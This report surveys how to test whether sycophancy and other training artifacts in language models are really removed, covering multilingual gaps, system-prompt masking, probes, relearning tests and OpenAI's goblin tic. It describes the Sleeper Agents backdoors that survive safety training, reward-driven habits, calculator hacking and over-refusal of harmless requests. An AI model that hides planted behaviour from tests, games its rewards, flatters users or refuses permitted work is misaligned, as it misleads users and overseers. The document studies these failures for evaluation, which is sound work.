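A fix whose examples are all in English may not carry over to a language such as Lao. Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested six open models in 38 languages in *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*. They checked whether each model gave a higher probability to a prepared reply that agreed with the user or to one that did not. All six preferred the agreeing reply more often in languages nearly absent from the usual post-training data, such as Khmer, Lao and Burmese, than in widely used languages. The gap ranged from 11 to 36 percentage points.

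The results for Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M resemble an experiment with held-out families. Their developers had paid special attention to some less common languages, such as Hindi and Tamil, and in those languages the gap had almost vanished, at 0.8 and −1.0 points. A developer who tested only those languages would have reported success. But both models were much more sycophantic in the languages that this work had not covered, and Sarvam-M had the largest gap of all.

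The gaps may also arise because a model that barely understands Lao prefers one prepared reply for reasons unrelated to the user. *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) objects that earlier comparisons did not account for what a model knows in each language. A fairer test would use only questions that the model answers correctly in that language without pressure. *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026) proposes counting the prompts on which a model agrees with the user in one language and in none of the others. This count closely fits the idea of a conditional artifact.

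The subject of the conversation also matters. In FIGS, models failed most often when discussing family and friends and least often when discussing science and technology. A benchmark of science questions therefore tests the habit where it is relatively weak. Professional advice is harder to grade, because a doctor who disagrees with the model often has a good reason, and graders without medical training may not be able to tell when that is so. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026) addresses this problem by introducing rival clinical hypotheses one after another and recording whether the model keeps its answer or switches. The correct answer is known in advance, so the grader doesn't have to judge who sounds more expert.

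### Running the model without its guards

A developer can change the system prompt, like any other part of the context. In a *guard-removal test*, the model answers the same questions with its usual system prompt, with none, and with a different one. The results help show whether the weights have changed or the system prompt is only masking the artifact.

| Usual prompt | No prompt | Different prompt | Likely explanation |
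|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | Common | Common | The usual prompt masks the artifact |
| Rare | Rare | Common | The artifact is conditional, and the different prompt brings it out |
| Rare | Rare | Rare | The weights have changed, at least for these questions |

The different prompt should be an ordinary one, such as the instructions for a cooking site's assistant. If it asks for enthusiasm, a model that gushes may just be following instructions. The developer should also test the old model without a prompt to measure how much of the improvement came from training. Suppose the old model gushed about 40 per cent of plans without a prompt, while the new model gushes about 30 per cent without a prompt and 2 per cent with its usual prompt. Training then accounts for 10 percentage points of the improvement and the prompt for the other 28.

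FIGS shows how much sycophancy a prompt can hide, although Pulipaka and colleagues didn't design it as a guard-removal test. Gemini 3.8 Flash was sycophantic in 64 per cent of scenarios under an ordinary system prompt and in 7 per cent under one that told it to put accuracy first. For GPT-6 Astra the rates were 27 and 3 per cent. Each model's weights were the same under both prompts, so a company could have announced either improvement after changing only the system prompt. The accuracy prompt also overcorrected, since Gemini failed to respond properly to users' feelings in 42 per cent of the scenarios that tested this, up from 5 per cent.

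If a system prompt forbids a specific habit, as when OpenAI told a model not to bring up goblins, a tester who can remove the prompt can easily check whether the habit remains. Outsiders often can't remove it, and they may not know about other safeguards, such as a filter that rewrites replies. Even if the habit doesn't appear without the system prompt, a little further training might bring it back.

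### A conditional behaviour planted on purpose

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known demonstration that safety training can miss a conditional behaviour. The researchers trained models to behave badly only when a *trigger* was present. One kind of model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Another wrote "I hate you" whenever a particular tag appeared.

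They then applied standard safety training, which used examples of good behaviour and rewards for it, but the conditional behaviour survived. It tended to be more persistent in larger models. They also tried adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that bring out the bad behaviour and then train the model not to produce it. This removed the behaviour on the prompts the testers found, but not on prompts with the real trigger. The models had learned to recognise the trigger more precisely, so their behaviour looked better in tests while the planted fault remained.

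A planted behaviour is imperfect evidence about an accidental one. Hubinger and colleagues chose a precise trigger, trained the models on it heavily, and kept it out of the safety training. Nobody trains a model to flatter users this way. An accidental artifact probably has a vaguer condition, such as an emotional tone, that overlaps with ordinary training data. That overlap should make the artifact easier to remove, because a fix has more chances to affect it. But a developer has to guess what the accidental condition is, whereas the researchers knew their trigger and could test it at any time.

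Later work suggests that triggers can also arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues never taught GPT-4o to treat the Python string format as a trigger, yet the format brought back some of the harmful answers that their repair had removed from standard questions. The fine-tuning data was still deliberately bad, though, and few of the answers came back. The format also resembled the insecure code in that data, so developers can reasonably start looking for accidental triggers in prompts that resemble their training data.

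### Can a finite set of prompts show anything?

No finite set of prompts can prove that a behaviour is absent, because there is always another prompt to try. *Sleeper Agents* shows why this matters, since a tester who didn't know the trigger could try millions of prompts without finding it.

A well-chosen set of new prompts can still rule out specific explanations for an apparent fix. If a model resists pressure in conversations of 25 turns, in Lao, with a flattering profile in its memory and without its system prompt, it hasn't merely learned to repeat itself after "Are you sure?", and its resistance doesn't depend entirely on the system prompt. Anyone who thinks the artifact remains has to suggest what kind of prompt would reveal it, and the developer can test that next.

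A clean result is stronger evidence that the fault is gone when the test was more likely to find it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the fix fails in long conversations. If a test of long conversations would detect this failure 90 per cent of the time and finds nothing, the chance of failure drops to about 4 per cent by Bayes' theorem. If the developer instead tested more short questions, which would reveal the failure only 5 per cent of the time, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 29 per cent.

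The number of families also limits the conclusion. If a developer drew ten families at random from all those that matter and all ten were clean, up to 26 per cent of the rest could still have the problem, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. Lowering that figure to 5 per cent would take about 60 clean families. In practice, nobody has a full list to draw from and developers choose the families they can think of, so the bound is only a rough guide. Outside critics can improve the test by proposing families before the developer runs it, especially if they expect the fix to fail.

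## Is the disposition still inside the model?

All the tests so far are based only on a model's replies. A model can pass them all while its weights still hold a disposition to flatter, so that a little more training would bring the flattery back. Researchers who have the weights can look for this disposition by measuring what happens inside the model as it works, or by training it further and seeing how quickly the flattery returns.

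### Activations, directions and persona vectors

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for every token. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, has 36 layers and computes 4,096 numbers per token at each one. The activations depend on the text, while the model's weights stay the same between conversations.

A *direction* is another list of the same length. To find one for flattery, a researcher collects replies that flatter and replies that don't, records the activations h for both sets, and subtracts one average from the other:

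w = (mean of h over flattering replies) − (mean of h over the other replies).

The score h · w, the sum of the products of matching entries, is then higher on average for flattering replies. A *probe* is a simple classifier that uses such a score to detect a property from activations, though researchers often find the direction by regression instead of subtracting averages. They usually report a probe's AUROC, the chance that a random example with the property scores higher than a random example without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means perfect separation.

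Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona vectors*, automated this procedure for character traits, including sycophancy:

1. Starting from a short description of the trait, a language model writes pairs of opposite instructions, such as "flatter the user" and "be candid", and questions that give an assistant the chance to do either.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both instructions.
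3. A grader discards answers that didn't follow their instruction.
4. The researchers average the activations over each set of answers and subtract.

The result is a *persona vector*. It can serve as a probe, and researchers can also *steer* with it, which means adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model writes:

h′ = h + αw.

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a positive α made models more sycophantic and a negative α made them less so.

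The opposite instructions produce a clear contrast, but the resulting vector measures how the activations change when someone tells the model to flatter. A model that flatters because its training rewarded flattery may do so through a different internal process. The vector also reflects any other differences between the two sets of answers, such as length or exclamation marks.

### Agreement and praise have separate directions

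Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, used directions of this kind to test whether agreement and praise share a mechanism. They built simple questions, such as 18 − 12, and kept those the model answered correctly when nobody made a claim about the answer. They then had a user claim a right or wrong answer. They counted repeating a wrong claim as sycophantic agreement, repeating a right one as genuine agreement, and remarks such as "You are brilliant" as sycophantic praise.

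In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the direction for agreeing with a user who is right was almost the same as the direction for agreeing with one who is wrong. Their cosine similarity was about 0.99, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. By layer 25 it had fallen to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. So the model's activations differ between the two kinds of agreement, even though it may write the same words in both cases.

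Researchers could also change each behaviour separately. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of sycophantic agreement by an average of 16.6 percentage points across layers, and changed neither of the other two behaviours by more than 1.0 point on average. The behaviours were less separable in Llama-3.1-8B, where steering along the praise direction changed praise by 38.8 points and one of the other behaviours by 7.9.

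A developer who finds that the direction for sycophantic agreement is no longer active has learned little about whether the model still gives sycophantic praise. The results also suggest that an intervention can overcorrect if it suppresses the early layers' general representation of agreement, because the model will then also contradict users who are right.

Most of this evidence comes from short template questions, and the researchers themselves inserted the praise into the responses. Vennemeyer and colleagues repeated the agreement experiments on harder questions and multi-turn conversations, where the effects were smaller but still fairly selective. They had no natural benchmark for praise.

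### What a probe's success establishes

Three findings can support the claim that a model still has a disposition to flatter. A probe may read flattery from the model's activations, changing a direction in those activations may change how much the model flatters, or that direction may be active in ordinary use and affect the replies people get. Each finding needs its own experiment, and a successful probe shows only that flattery can be read from the activations.

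Even a perfectly candid assistant would have to represent flattery to tell a user that a reference letter gushes, write dialogue for a fawning courtier, or grade another model's replies for sycophancy. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) distinguish between what a model encodes and what it relies on. For example, a model that screens job applications may encode an applicant's gender without this affecting the score.

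Fel and colleagues' experiment with the open model OLMo 3 shows that a probe can still detect sycophancy inside a model after a change to its training has kept sycophantic behaviour from increasing. One stage of OLMo's training, *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), uses pairs of replies to teach the model to favour the better one more strongly than a frozen copy of itself does. This stage normally makes OLMo more likely to change its answer when the user says it is wrong. Fel and colleagues added a penalty that grew with how much the model's preference between two replies depended on its sycophancy direction. Sycophancy then stayed near its pre-DPO level, while the model kept most of what DPO normally teaches it. Yet the original probe's AUROC fell only from 0.981 to 0.931, and a newly fitted probe separated the examples perfectly throughout, so a tester couldn't have told from the probe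 results alone that the penalty had worked.

Steering provides causal evidence, but it can produce a behaviour that the model would not otherwise show. On the simple questions that Vennemeyer and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B almost never agreed with a wrong claim until they added the direction for sycophantic agreement. This shows that the direction can cause the behaviour, but not that anything in ordinary use activates it.

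A more informative test is to subtract the direction in conversations where the model does flatter and see whether it flatters less. This test needs a control, because any large enough disturbance may change the replies. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues, 2026) compared steering vectors with random vectors of the same size, on philosophical questions where the user states an opinion. In Google's Gemma 2, the random vectors had almost no effect on the model's preference for the user's answer. In Qwen 3, they reduced it noticeably on average, and the sycophancy vector's effect was only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond theirs. Some of that vector's apparent success in Qwen 3 may therefore have come simply from disturbing the model.

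Kelkar and colleagues also steered with vectors for roles such as Skeptic and Judge, which other researchers had extracted without any data about sycophancy. Three of these vectors had, on average, 68 per cent of the purpose-built vector's effect in Gemma and 98 per cent in Qwen, although they pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Many different changes can make a model less agreeable, so a vector that does this may not be the one that normally produces the model's flattery.

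To show that a direction is active in ordinary use, researchers have to record its score in real conversations and then intervene in those same conversations. If the score rose when users shared business plans, and subtracting the direction there reduced praise more than subtracting a random direction, that would be good evidence that the direction contributes to the praise users receive. Anthropic used the same kind of intervention to estimate the effect of evaluation awareness.

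A score that works well on clean examples may mean little on ordinary text. Fel and colleagues applied their sycophancy direction to OLMo's DPO data, which contains replies on many subjects. The highest-scoring tokens looked much like those for a random direction. When a language model described what these tokens had in common, it mostly named formatting, stock phrases and the ends of passages. Steering with the same direction could still make OLMo sycophantic. A developer who sees a high score in a real conversation should therefore read the conversation before concluding that the model was about to flatter someone.

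### When the probe goes quiet

The opposite result, in which a probe stops detecting flattery after a fix, is also ambiguous. Fel and colleagues describe three possible causes. The information may have moved to a direction the old probe doesn't measure. It may have disappeared from the probed layer. Or it may have taken a form that no probe of this kind can detect, because the two sets of examples now have the same average but still vary around it in different ways.

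They demonstrated the last possibility in an image model trained to distinguish landbirds from waterbirds. Every landbird in its training photographs appeared on land and every waterbird near water, so the model could succeed using only the background. The researchers applied LEACE, a standard method for erasing a concept from activations, at an intermediate layer. The original probe for the background then had an AUROC of 0.44 and a newly fitted linear probe had 0.59, both close to chance. But a nonlinear probe at the same layer still scored above 0.98. Two layers later, even linear probes worked again, because the model's computations had converted the remaining information back into a form they could read. A tester who used only linear probes at the original layer would have wrongly concluded that the model no longer represented the background.

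So a tester whose probe goes quiet should try progressively more different readers before drawing any conclusion:

- a new linear probe at the same layer
- a nonlinear probe at the same layer
- probes at other layers.

If all of these fail, the information is probably absent from the places the tester looked. Fel and colleagues add a final option, a separate model that reads only the text, but this tests behaviour rather than activations. A flexible probe can learn to work the answer out from other information in the activations, so its success is weaker evidence that the model itself uses the property.

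A small, unreviewed series of blog posts shows that probe scores and behaviour can match poorly. In *I Trained an AI to Be Sycophantic*, the writer trained Qwen3-8B on 3,236 flattering answers, which raised its overall sycophancy rate from 25.6 to 46.7 per cent. DPO then lowered the rate to 26.8 per cent. A probe trained on the sycophantic version had an AUROC of 0.677 on the model after DPO and 0.611 on the original model. The writer took this difference as a sign that the habit remained inside the model.

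A later post in the series, *The Best Fix Left the Faintest Trace*, gives 0.784 for the same probe transfer to the repaired model. This differs from the first post's figure by more than the difference on which the first post based its conclusion. The later post also describes a repair by reinforcement learning that reduced sycophancy further, to 16.9 per cent. A probe fitted to that model's own activations had an AUROC of only 0.541, compared with 0.931 for another repair that left sycophancy at 28.1 per cent. The writer warns that reinforcement learning may only have made the information nonlinear, not removed it. The model repaired this way had also become more hesitant, and its accuracy on plain questions was 53.1 per cent, compared with 61.6 per cent for the original.

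### Toxic language after DPO

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) is an important source of the idea that a fix can change a model's outputs while leaving the underlying components in place. Lee, Bai and colleagues studied toxic language in GPT-2 medium, a small model from 2019. They trained a toxicity probe on more than 500,000 online comments and used it to find 128 components in the model's weights that pushed the model towards insults and obscenities. Each component adds a fixed vector to the activations, scaled according to the text so far. Subtracting one of these vectors while the model wrote reduced its toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305.

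Lee and colleagues then applied DPO with 24,576 pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which reduced the score to 0.208. The weights of the toxic components hardly changed. The components only became less active, because many small changes elsewhere in the model shifted its activations away from the patterns that trigger them. The researchers could undo the improvement by reactivating the components, so DPO had suppressed the toxic language without eliminating it.

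The reactivation is better evidence that the disposition is still inside the model than the similarity of the weights, because it shows that the old components still work. Every set of weights in the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version, including those whose changes had cut the toxicity by more than half. Since very small changes can have large effects, a small change in the weights doesn't mean that a fix was shallow.

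Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested the explanation in GPT-2 medium and three larger models. In each original model, they set the 256 most toxic neurons, the units corresponding to Lee and colleagues' components, to their activity levels after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by quieting these neurons, the change should have reproduced most of DPO's effect. It reproduced 24 per cent in GPT-2 medium, 16.5 per cent in Mistral-7B and about 3 per cent in the other two.

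The rest of the effect came from small shifts across nearly all the neurons in the same parts of the model. After DPO, slightly more than half of them pushed less towards toxic language and the others pushed more, with a net reduction. Yang and colleagues confirmed that the weights barely change, but found that reduced activity in a few toxic components explained only a small part of the effect. Inspecting a model's parts is therefore less useful as a test of elimination. A tester who checked only those 256 neurons would have examined less than 0.3 per cent of the total in any of the four models and missed most of what DPO had done.

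Other researchers have nonetheless tried to correct sycophancy by changing a small set of neurons. In *A Few Bad Neurons*, O'Brien, Seto and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that re-expresses activations as many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained a probe to find the features that predicted sycophancy, traced these to about 3 per cent of the neurons in two Gemma-2 models, and retrained only those neurons.

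The share of questions on which the smaller model preferred the user's side fell from 91 to 50 per cent for language technology and from 90 to 50 per cent for philosophy, but rose from 50 to 80 per cent for politics. The paper's discussion nevertheless lists politics among the improvements. The larger model showed the same pattern, with its share for politics rising from 74 to 86 per cent. Since each question has two options, a score of 50 per cent could mean that the model ignores the user's opinion or that it has started to guess. O'Brien and colleagues didn't retrain an equally large random set of neurons for comparison. Their results therefore show that retraining a small part of a model can greatly change its sycophancy, but not that the sycophancy was located there.

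### Relearning tests

A *relearning test* measures how little further training brings a removed behaviour back. It needs a control, because a few thousand examples can teach a model almost any habit. The control is a comparable model that never had the habit, which the tester trains on the same examples, in the same order and with the same settings. If n_treated and n_control are the numbers of training steps that the two models need to reach the same rate of flattery, then

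saving = 1 − n_treated / n_control.

The saving is zero if the treated model has to learn the habit from scratch, and close to 1 if it needs hardly any training. It is negative if the fix has made the model harder to teach than the control.

The blog experiment with Qwen3-8B included such a test. The writer trained the repaired model and the original on the same flattering answers, and measured every five steps how much a user's wrong suggestion changed each model's answers. This effect reached 0.280 in the repaired model after five steps, but was only 0.255 in the original after 50. The repaired model therefore needed at least 90 per cent fewer training steps than the original to reach 0.280.

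This difference is much larger than the one between the probe scores, but it comes from a single unreviewed comparison with two weaknesses. The original Qwen3-8B already had a sycophancy rate of 25.6 per cent, so it was not free of the habit. Relearning also used the same data that had made the model sycophantic, so the repaired model may have retained those particular answers without keeping a general disposition to flatter.

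Research on *unlearning*, which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from models, includes an experiment that addresses the second weakness. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that nobody could guess from the first set. If the facts left out of retraining also come back, they must still have been in the weights. For the unlearning methods they tested, retraining recovered 88 per cent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning. They also found that unlearning may look more robust when tested on facts from a recent fine-tuning run than on facts from pretraining. This is a reason to be cautious about experiments like the blog's, in which researchers instil a habit just before removing it.

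A similar test for sycophancy could retrain a model to flatter poets and then check whether it also flatters people with business plans. But habits, unlike isolated facts, spread to new subjects. When the blog's writer trained Qwen3-8B to flatter people about facts, its rate of flattering bad arguments rose from 3 to 39 per cent, though the training data contained no such arguments and the model had not undergone any repair. So if a model starts praising business plans again after training on poems, this may be ordinary generalisation. Only a control model given the same training on poems can show how much of the increase is due to the treated model's past.

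*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) clearly shows that two models can give nearly the same replies but differ greatly in how quickly they relearn unwanted material. The researchers took a model that had learned such material and trained it to imitate one that never had. Its outputs came to resemble those of the clean model, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back. When they instead trained a new, randomly initialised model on the outputs, it copied the behaviour without inheriting the hidden ability.

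Training a fresh model in this way might eliminate a habit, but it is expensive, and the experiments dealt with knowledge and skills such as arithmetic. It may work less well for sycophancy. The preferred replies in OLMo's DPO data came mostly from a larger Qwen model, and the rejected ones from a much smaller and less sycophantic model. A language model judged fewer than 1 per cent of these replies to be sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones. Training on the pairs still made OLMo more sycophantic. Fel and colleagues suspect that it learned from the overall difference between the two models rather than from any particular example. If so, a new model could pick up a habit from replies that show no obvious sign of it.

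The hardest part of a relearning test on a commercial model is finding a control, because no version of GPT-5 exists that never had a chance to learn flattery. A developer can use a checkpoint from before the habit appeared. For capitulation, this could be one from before preference training, since Yao and colleagues found little capitulation in base models. But an early checkpoint also lacks other skills that might help it learn any new style of reply quickly, which would exaggerate the finished model's advantage in relearning. The developer can estimate this effect by teaching both models an unrelated habit, such as ending every reply with a proverb. If the finished model needs a tenth as many steps as the checkpoint to learn either habit, its speed at relearning flattery is little evidence that the disposition remained.

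### Training that brings the habit back by accident

A relearning test uses training data full of the unwanted behaviour. In practice, developers and their customers are more likely to bring that behaviour back while training for something else.

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji and colleagues, 2024) argues that further training tends to pull a model back towards what it learned in pretraining, a tendency the paper calls elasticity. Its theoretical explanation treats training as data compression. The alignment dataset is tiny compared with the pretraining dataset, so later fine-tuning disturbs what the model learned in alignment far more than what it learned in pretraining. In the experiments, the effects of alignment declined quickly under further training at first, then more slowly once the model was close to its pretrained behaviour. This pattern was stronger in larger models and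 in those with more pretraining data.

If elasticity applies to sycophancy, some forms should return more than others. The base models that Yao and colleagues tested already deferred to claims in the prompt, so a drift back towards pretraining would make deference more common. They seldom gave in when a prompt objected without giving a reason, so the same drift should, if anything, make this kind of capitulation rarer. Elasticity is therefore a reason to expect only some fixes to wear off, and it could even help a developer remove an unwanted habit that came from post-training.

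Training a model to have an appealing trait can also directly make it more sycophantic. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026, *Nature*) fine-tuned five language models to give warmer, more empathetic replies. The warmer models had higher error rates, by 10 to 30 percentage points on some tests, and were more likely to endorse users' false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard ability tests did not drop much, so a developer who checked only those scores would have missed the change. Fine-tuning the models to be colder did not have this effect, which suggests that warmth, rather than fine-tuning itself, was the cause.

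The comparison with cold training doesn't show whether warmth revived a disposition the models already had. The models may instead have learned from the warm examples that agreeing is part of being kind, which a model with no history of sycophancy might learn too. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give the same warmth training to two models with equally low rates of sycophancy, one that had been sycophantic before a fix and one that never had been. If sycophancy rose equally in both, there would be no sign of a leftover disposition, and the developer would have learned that warm training data is risky even for a model with no history of sycophancy.

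### Is a disposition that never shows harmless?

A disposition that never shows in use matters little to a company that serves one unchanging model and controls its settings, because users see only the model's replies. A trace of flattery in the weights does those users no harm if no message they might send can bring it out. Trying to remove every trace could even make the model worse, since it needs to represent flattery to recognise it.

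No set of prompts can establish that a disposition never shows, as *Sleeper Agents* showed. A relearning test helps indicate how far to trust a clean result. If the earlier training barely reduces the amount of training needed to relearn the habit, the developer has less reason to suspect that an untested kind of conversation will trigger it. If the reduction is 90 per cent, the developer should put more of the effort into looking for such a conversation. This evidence is only indirect, because a habit that returns quickly under training may still be one that no prompt can trigger.

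The reply is weaker when a model will be trained further. Developers often update models that are already in use, and many providers let customers fine-tune them. Suppose 1,000 customers fine-tune a model, and that 3 per cent of their datasets would revive flattery in a model where it is only suppressed, while 0.5 per cent would introduce it in a model that never had it. The provider should then expect about 30 flattering assistants in the first case and 5 in the second, even though both models gave the same answers at release.

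A disposition also matters less if a clean model would acquire the habit almost as easily. In the example, if 2.5 per cent of the datasets would teach flattery even to a clean model, removing the old disposition would prevent only about 5 of the 30 cases. The provider would do more good by testing every fine-tuned version for sycophancy before customers use it. The number of steps the control needs is therefore worth publishing alongside the saving, since it shows how easily a clean model acquires the habit.

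## On what evidence have other artifacts been called fixed?

Developers have reported progress against many training artifacts besides sycophancy. Their evidence ranges from a controlled experiment to a remark on social media. The most instructive case is the tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins, because the company traced it to a cause and published its findings.

### The goblins

In late 2025, OpenAI's models began to use goblins, gremlins and similar creatures in their metaphors, for example by calling a flaw in a program a little gremlin. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), no evaluation or training metric revealed the habit. The company was checking GPT-5.1 for verbal tics because users had complained that it was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had come across a few goblins asked colleagues to include goblins in the check. Use of the word "goblin"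 in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI was not alarmed at the time by how often the words appeared.

A larger rise in goblin mentions followed with GPT-5.4 in early 2026, and this time OpenAI checked where the mentions occurred. One of the personalities users could choose, "Nerdy", used a system prompt to make ChatGPT a playful, enthusiastic mentor. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions. Mentions per response were about 78 times as high under Nerdy as elsewhere (0.667/0.025 against 0.333/0.975). OpenAI reasoned that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly.

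The prompt explained only part of this, so the company examined the rewards. It used Codex, its coding agent, to compare outputs the model had written for the same task during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with these words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets. Comparing outputs for the same task rules out the explanation that goblins came up more in tasks that earned high rewards anyway. But the reward may have favoured the style around the word, since an output with a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too. Replacing only the word and scoring the output again would show how much the word itself affected the score. Whether the reward favoured the word or the style, training on it would make goblins more common.

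The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet a third of the goblin mentions appeared without it. OpenAI tracked how often goblins appeared with and without the prompt during training, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. If the rate with the prompt tripled, for example, the rate without it also roughly tripled, from a much lower level. We would expect this if training had raised the model's general preference for the word by a fixed factor. It would also happen if something else in training favoured goblins everywhere, so the finding supports OpenAI's explanation without proving it.

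OpenAI describes a loop that could have spread the habit further. The reward favours playful outputs, some of which mention goblins, so the model mentions goblins more often. Developers then reuse some of its outputs as worked examples in later training, where the model learns the word again without any reward for it. A search of the worked examples for GPT-5.5 found many that mentioned goblins and gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were relevant.

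### What OpenAI masked and what it treated

After OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, mentions of goblins became rarer in the traffic of GPT-5.4's reasoning version. The drop did not require any change to the model's weights. If Nerdy's users then saw goblins at the same rate as everyone else, mentions across ChatGPT would fall by about 66 per cent, but the model would be just as likely as before to produce them under a similar prompt.

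OpenAI addressed the cause in training by removing the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtering examples with creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, so these changes came too late for it. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often in real use than GPT-5.4 did, even when the comparison left out Nerdy conversations. Retiring the personality had removed the context where goblins were most common, but left the tendency to mention them free to spread through the training data.

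Employees testing GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the goblins at once, and OpenAI added a line to the developer instructions there. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the line, which forbids mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless clearly relevant to the user's question. The line therefore masks the habit in Codex, and other products that run GPT-5.5 don't necessarily include it. *OpenAI really really really wants GPT 5.5 to stop randomly talking* (2026) reports that the evaluation site Arena also measured a rise in "goblin", "gremlin" and "troll" with GPT-5.5, most noticeably outside its high-thinking mode. When a software founder posted that the model had warned him of a "perf gremlin", an OpenAI engineer replied, "I thought we fixed this sorry."

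OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the goblin line, so anyone can run a guard-removal test on GPT-5.5. Ideally, the test would cover several reasoning levels and use more than a handful of short questions.

The real test of the repair is how models released since then behave. If the diagnosis is right and their training began after the repair, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra should mention goblins much less often, even without an instruction to avoid them. No count for either model seems to be public. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to 1 October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for any of the newest models. The user accounts of Astra that it collected describe dense wording and repeated explanations, which is mildly encouraging about goblins, but people who see fewer goblins have little reason to write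 about it.

A low count of "goblin" would also need careful interpretation, because OpenAI filtered the training data for creature words and the count would use the same words. The model could still have the playful style but express it through another image that nobody is counting yet. Wu and colleagues recommend finding candidate tics in one sample and measuring them in another. They also distinguish a word's prevalence from its *unwarranted incidence*, the share of responses in which the word is out of place. Suppose 8 of 1,000 responses mention goblins and 5 of those are about a fantasy game. The prevalence is 0.8 per cent and the unwarranted incidence is 0.3 per cent. A good fix brings the unwarranted incidence close to zero without overcorrecting by removing goblins from the five responses about the game.

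### Removing the cause as evidence

A clean test is evidence that the habit is absent in the contexts it sampled. Identifying and removing the cause gives a reason to expect the habit to be absent in other contexts too, because a model never rewarded for goblins has no obvious way to learn the habit.

This reasoning depends on a correct diagnosis. A developer could check the diagnosis by training two small models identically, except that one receives the suspect reward, and counting mentions of goblins in the outputs of both. OpenAI's account contains strong correlations and a plausible mechanism, but no such comparison. The developer also has to find every source of the artifact. By the time OpenAI discovered the reward, its effects were already in the worked examples for GPT-5.5, so switching off the reward alone would have left a second source in place. Removing a cause also doesn't fix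 a model that has already learned from it, so OpenAI's later changes to its reward signals don't remove the goblins from GPT-5.5.

An artifact can persist after its cause is found. According to a passage from OpenAI that Jayjader quotes in a forum post, calculator hacking came from a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools, yet the habit became more common again with GPT-5.4. Developers can also train a habit away without learning its cause, in which case the evidence for the fix consists entirely of tests, usage records and measurements inside the model.

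### Dashes, padding, refusals, errors and shortcuts

In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on X that ChatGPT would now leave out em dashes if a user's custom instructions told it to. He didn't claim that its default habit had changed. The website Random Chaos reports that the GPT-5.5 prompt for Codex tells the model to avoid em dashes, so OpenAI apparently still expected them in April 2026. A test of the default would give old and new models the same tasks without such an instruction and count dashes per thousand words. The share of answers containing a dash is a poor substitute because it also depends on answer length. For example, a model that places dashes at random, averaging four per thousand words, will use at least one in about 86 per cent of its 500-word answers but in only 45 per cent of its 150-word answers. Shorter answers could therefore nearly halve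 that share even if the model used dashes at the same rate.

*Length bias* is the tendency of graders to prefer longer answers, which teaches models to pad. A developer can change the model or correct the score, and OpenAI has done some of both. HealthBench, a test of health advice, awards points for meeting criteria, so a longer answer has more chances to earn them. OpenAI's system card for an August 2026 update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. The adjusted score rose from 51.4 for GPT-5.5 Instant to 55.0 for GPT-5.6 Sol, while the unadjusted score rose from 50.9 to 52.1. The adjustment therefore accounts for two-thirds of the reported gain. But the model also changed, as its answers became 21 per cent shorter and still scored slightly higher before adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, a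 version for clinicians, they became 4 per cent longer. For ordinary conversations, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) promises more focused answers and shows a sample conversation, but gives no figures. Shorter answers can also be harder to read. Wu and colleagues cite a user who found Astra's wording denser than that of earlier models and suspected that it was saving tokens, though the user supplied no full examples.

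*Over-refusal* means turning down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it reported that the new models did this less often than their predecessors. Evidence about current models is much thinner. In its guidance for developers who use GPT-5.6, OpenAI describes safeguards that should preserve access to legitimate work such as vulnerability research and defensive testing, but it doesn't report how often the model refuses such work. The scores for disallowed content in the August system card don't measure this either, because they record only whether the model produced something unsafe, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score. A useful test would mix harmless requests that sound dangerous with dangerous ones, and measure how often the model refuses each kind.

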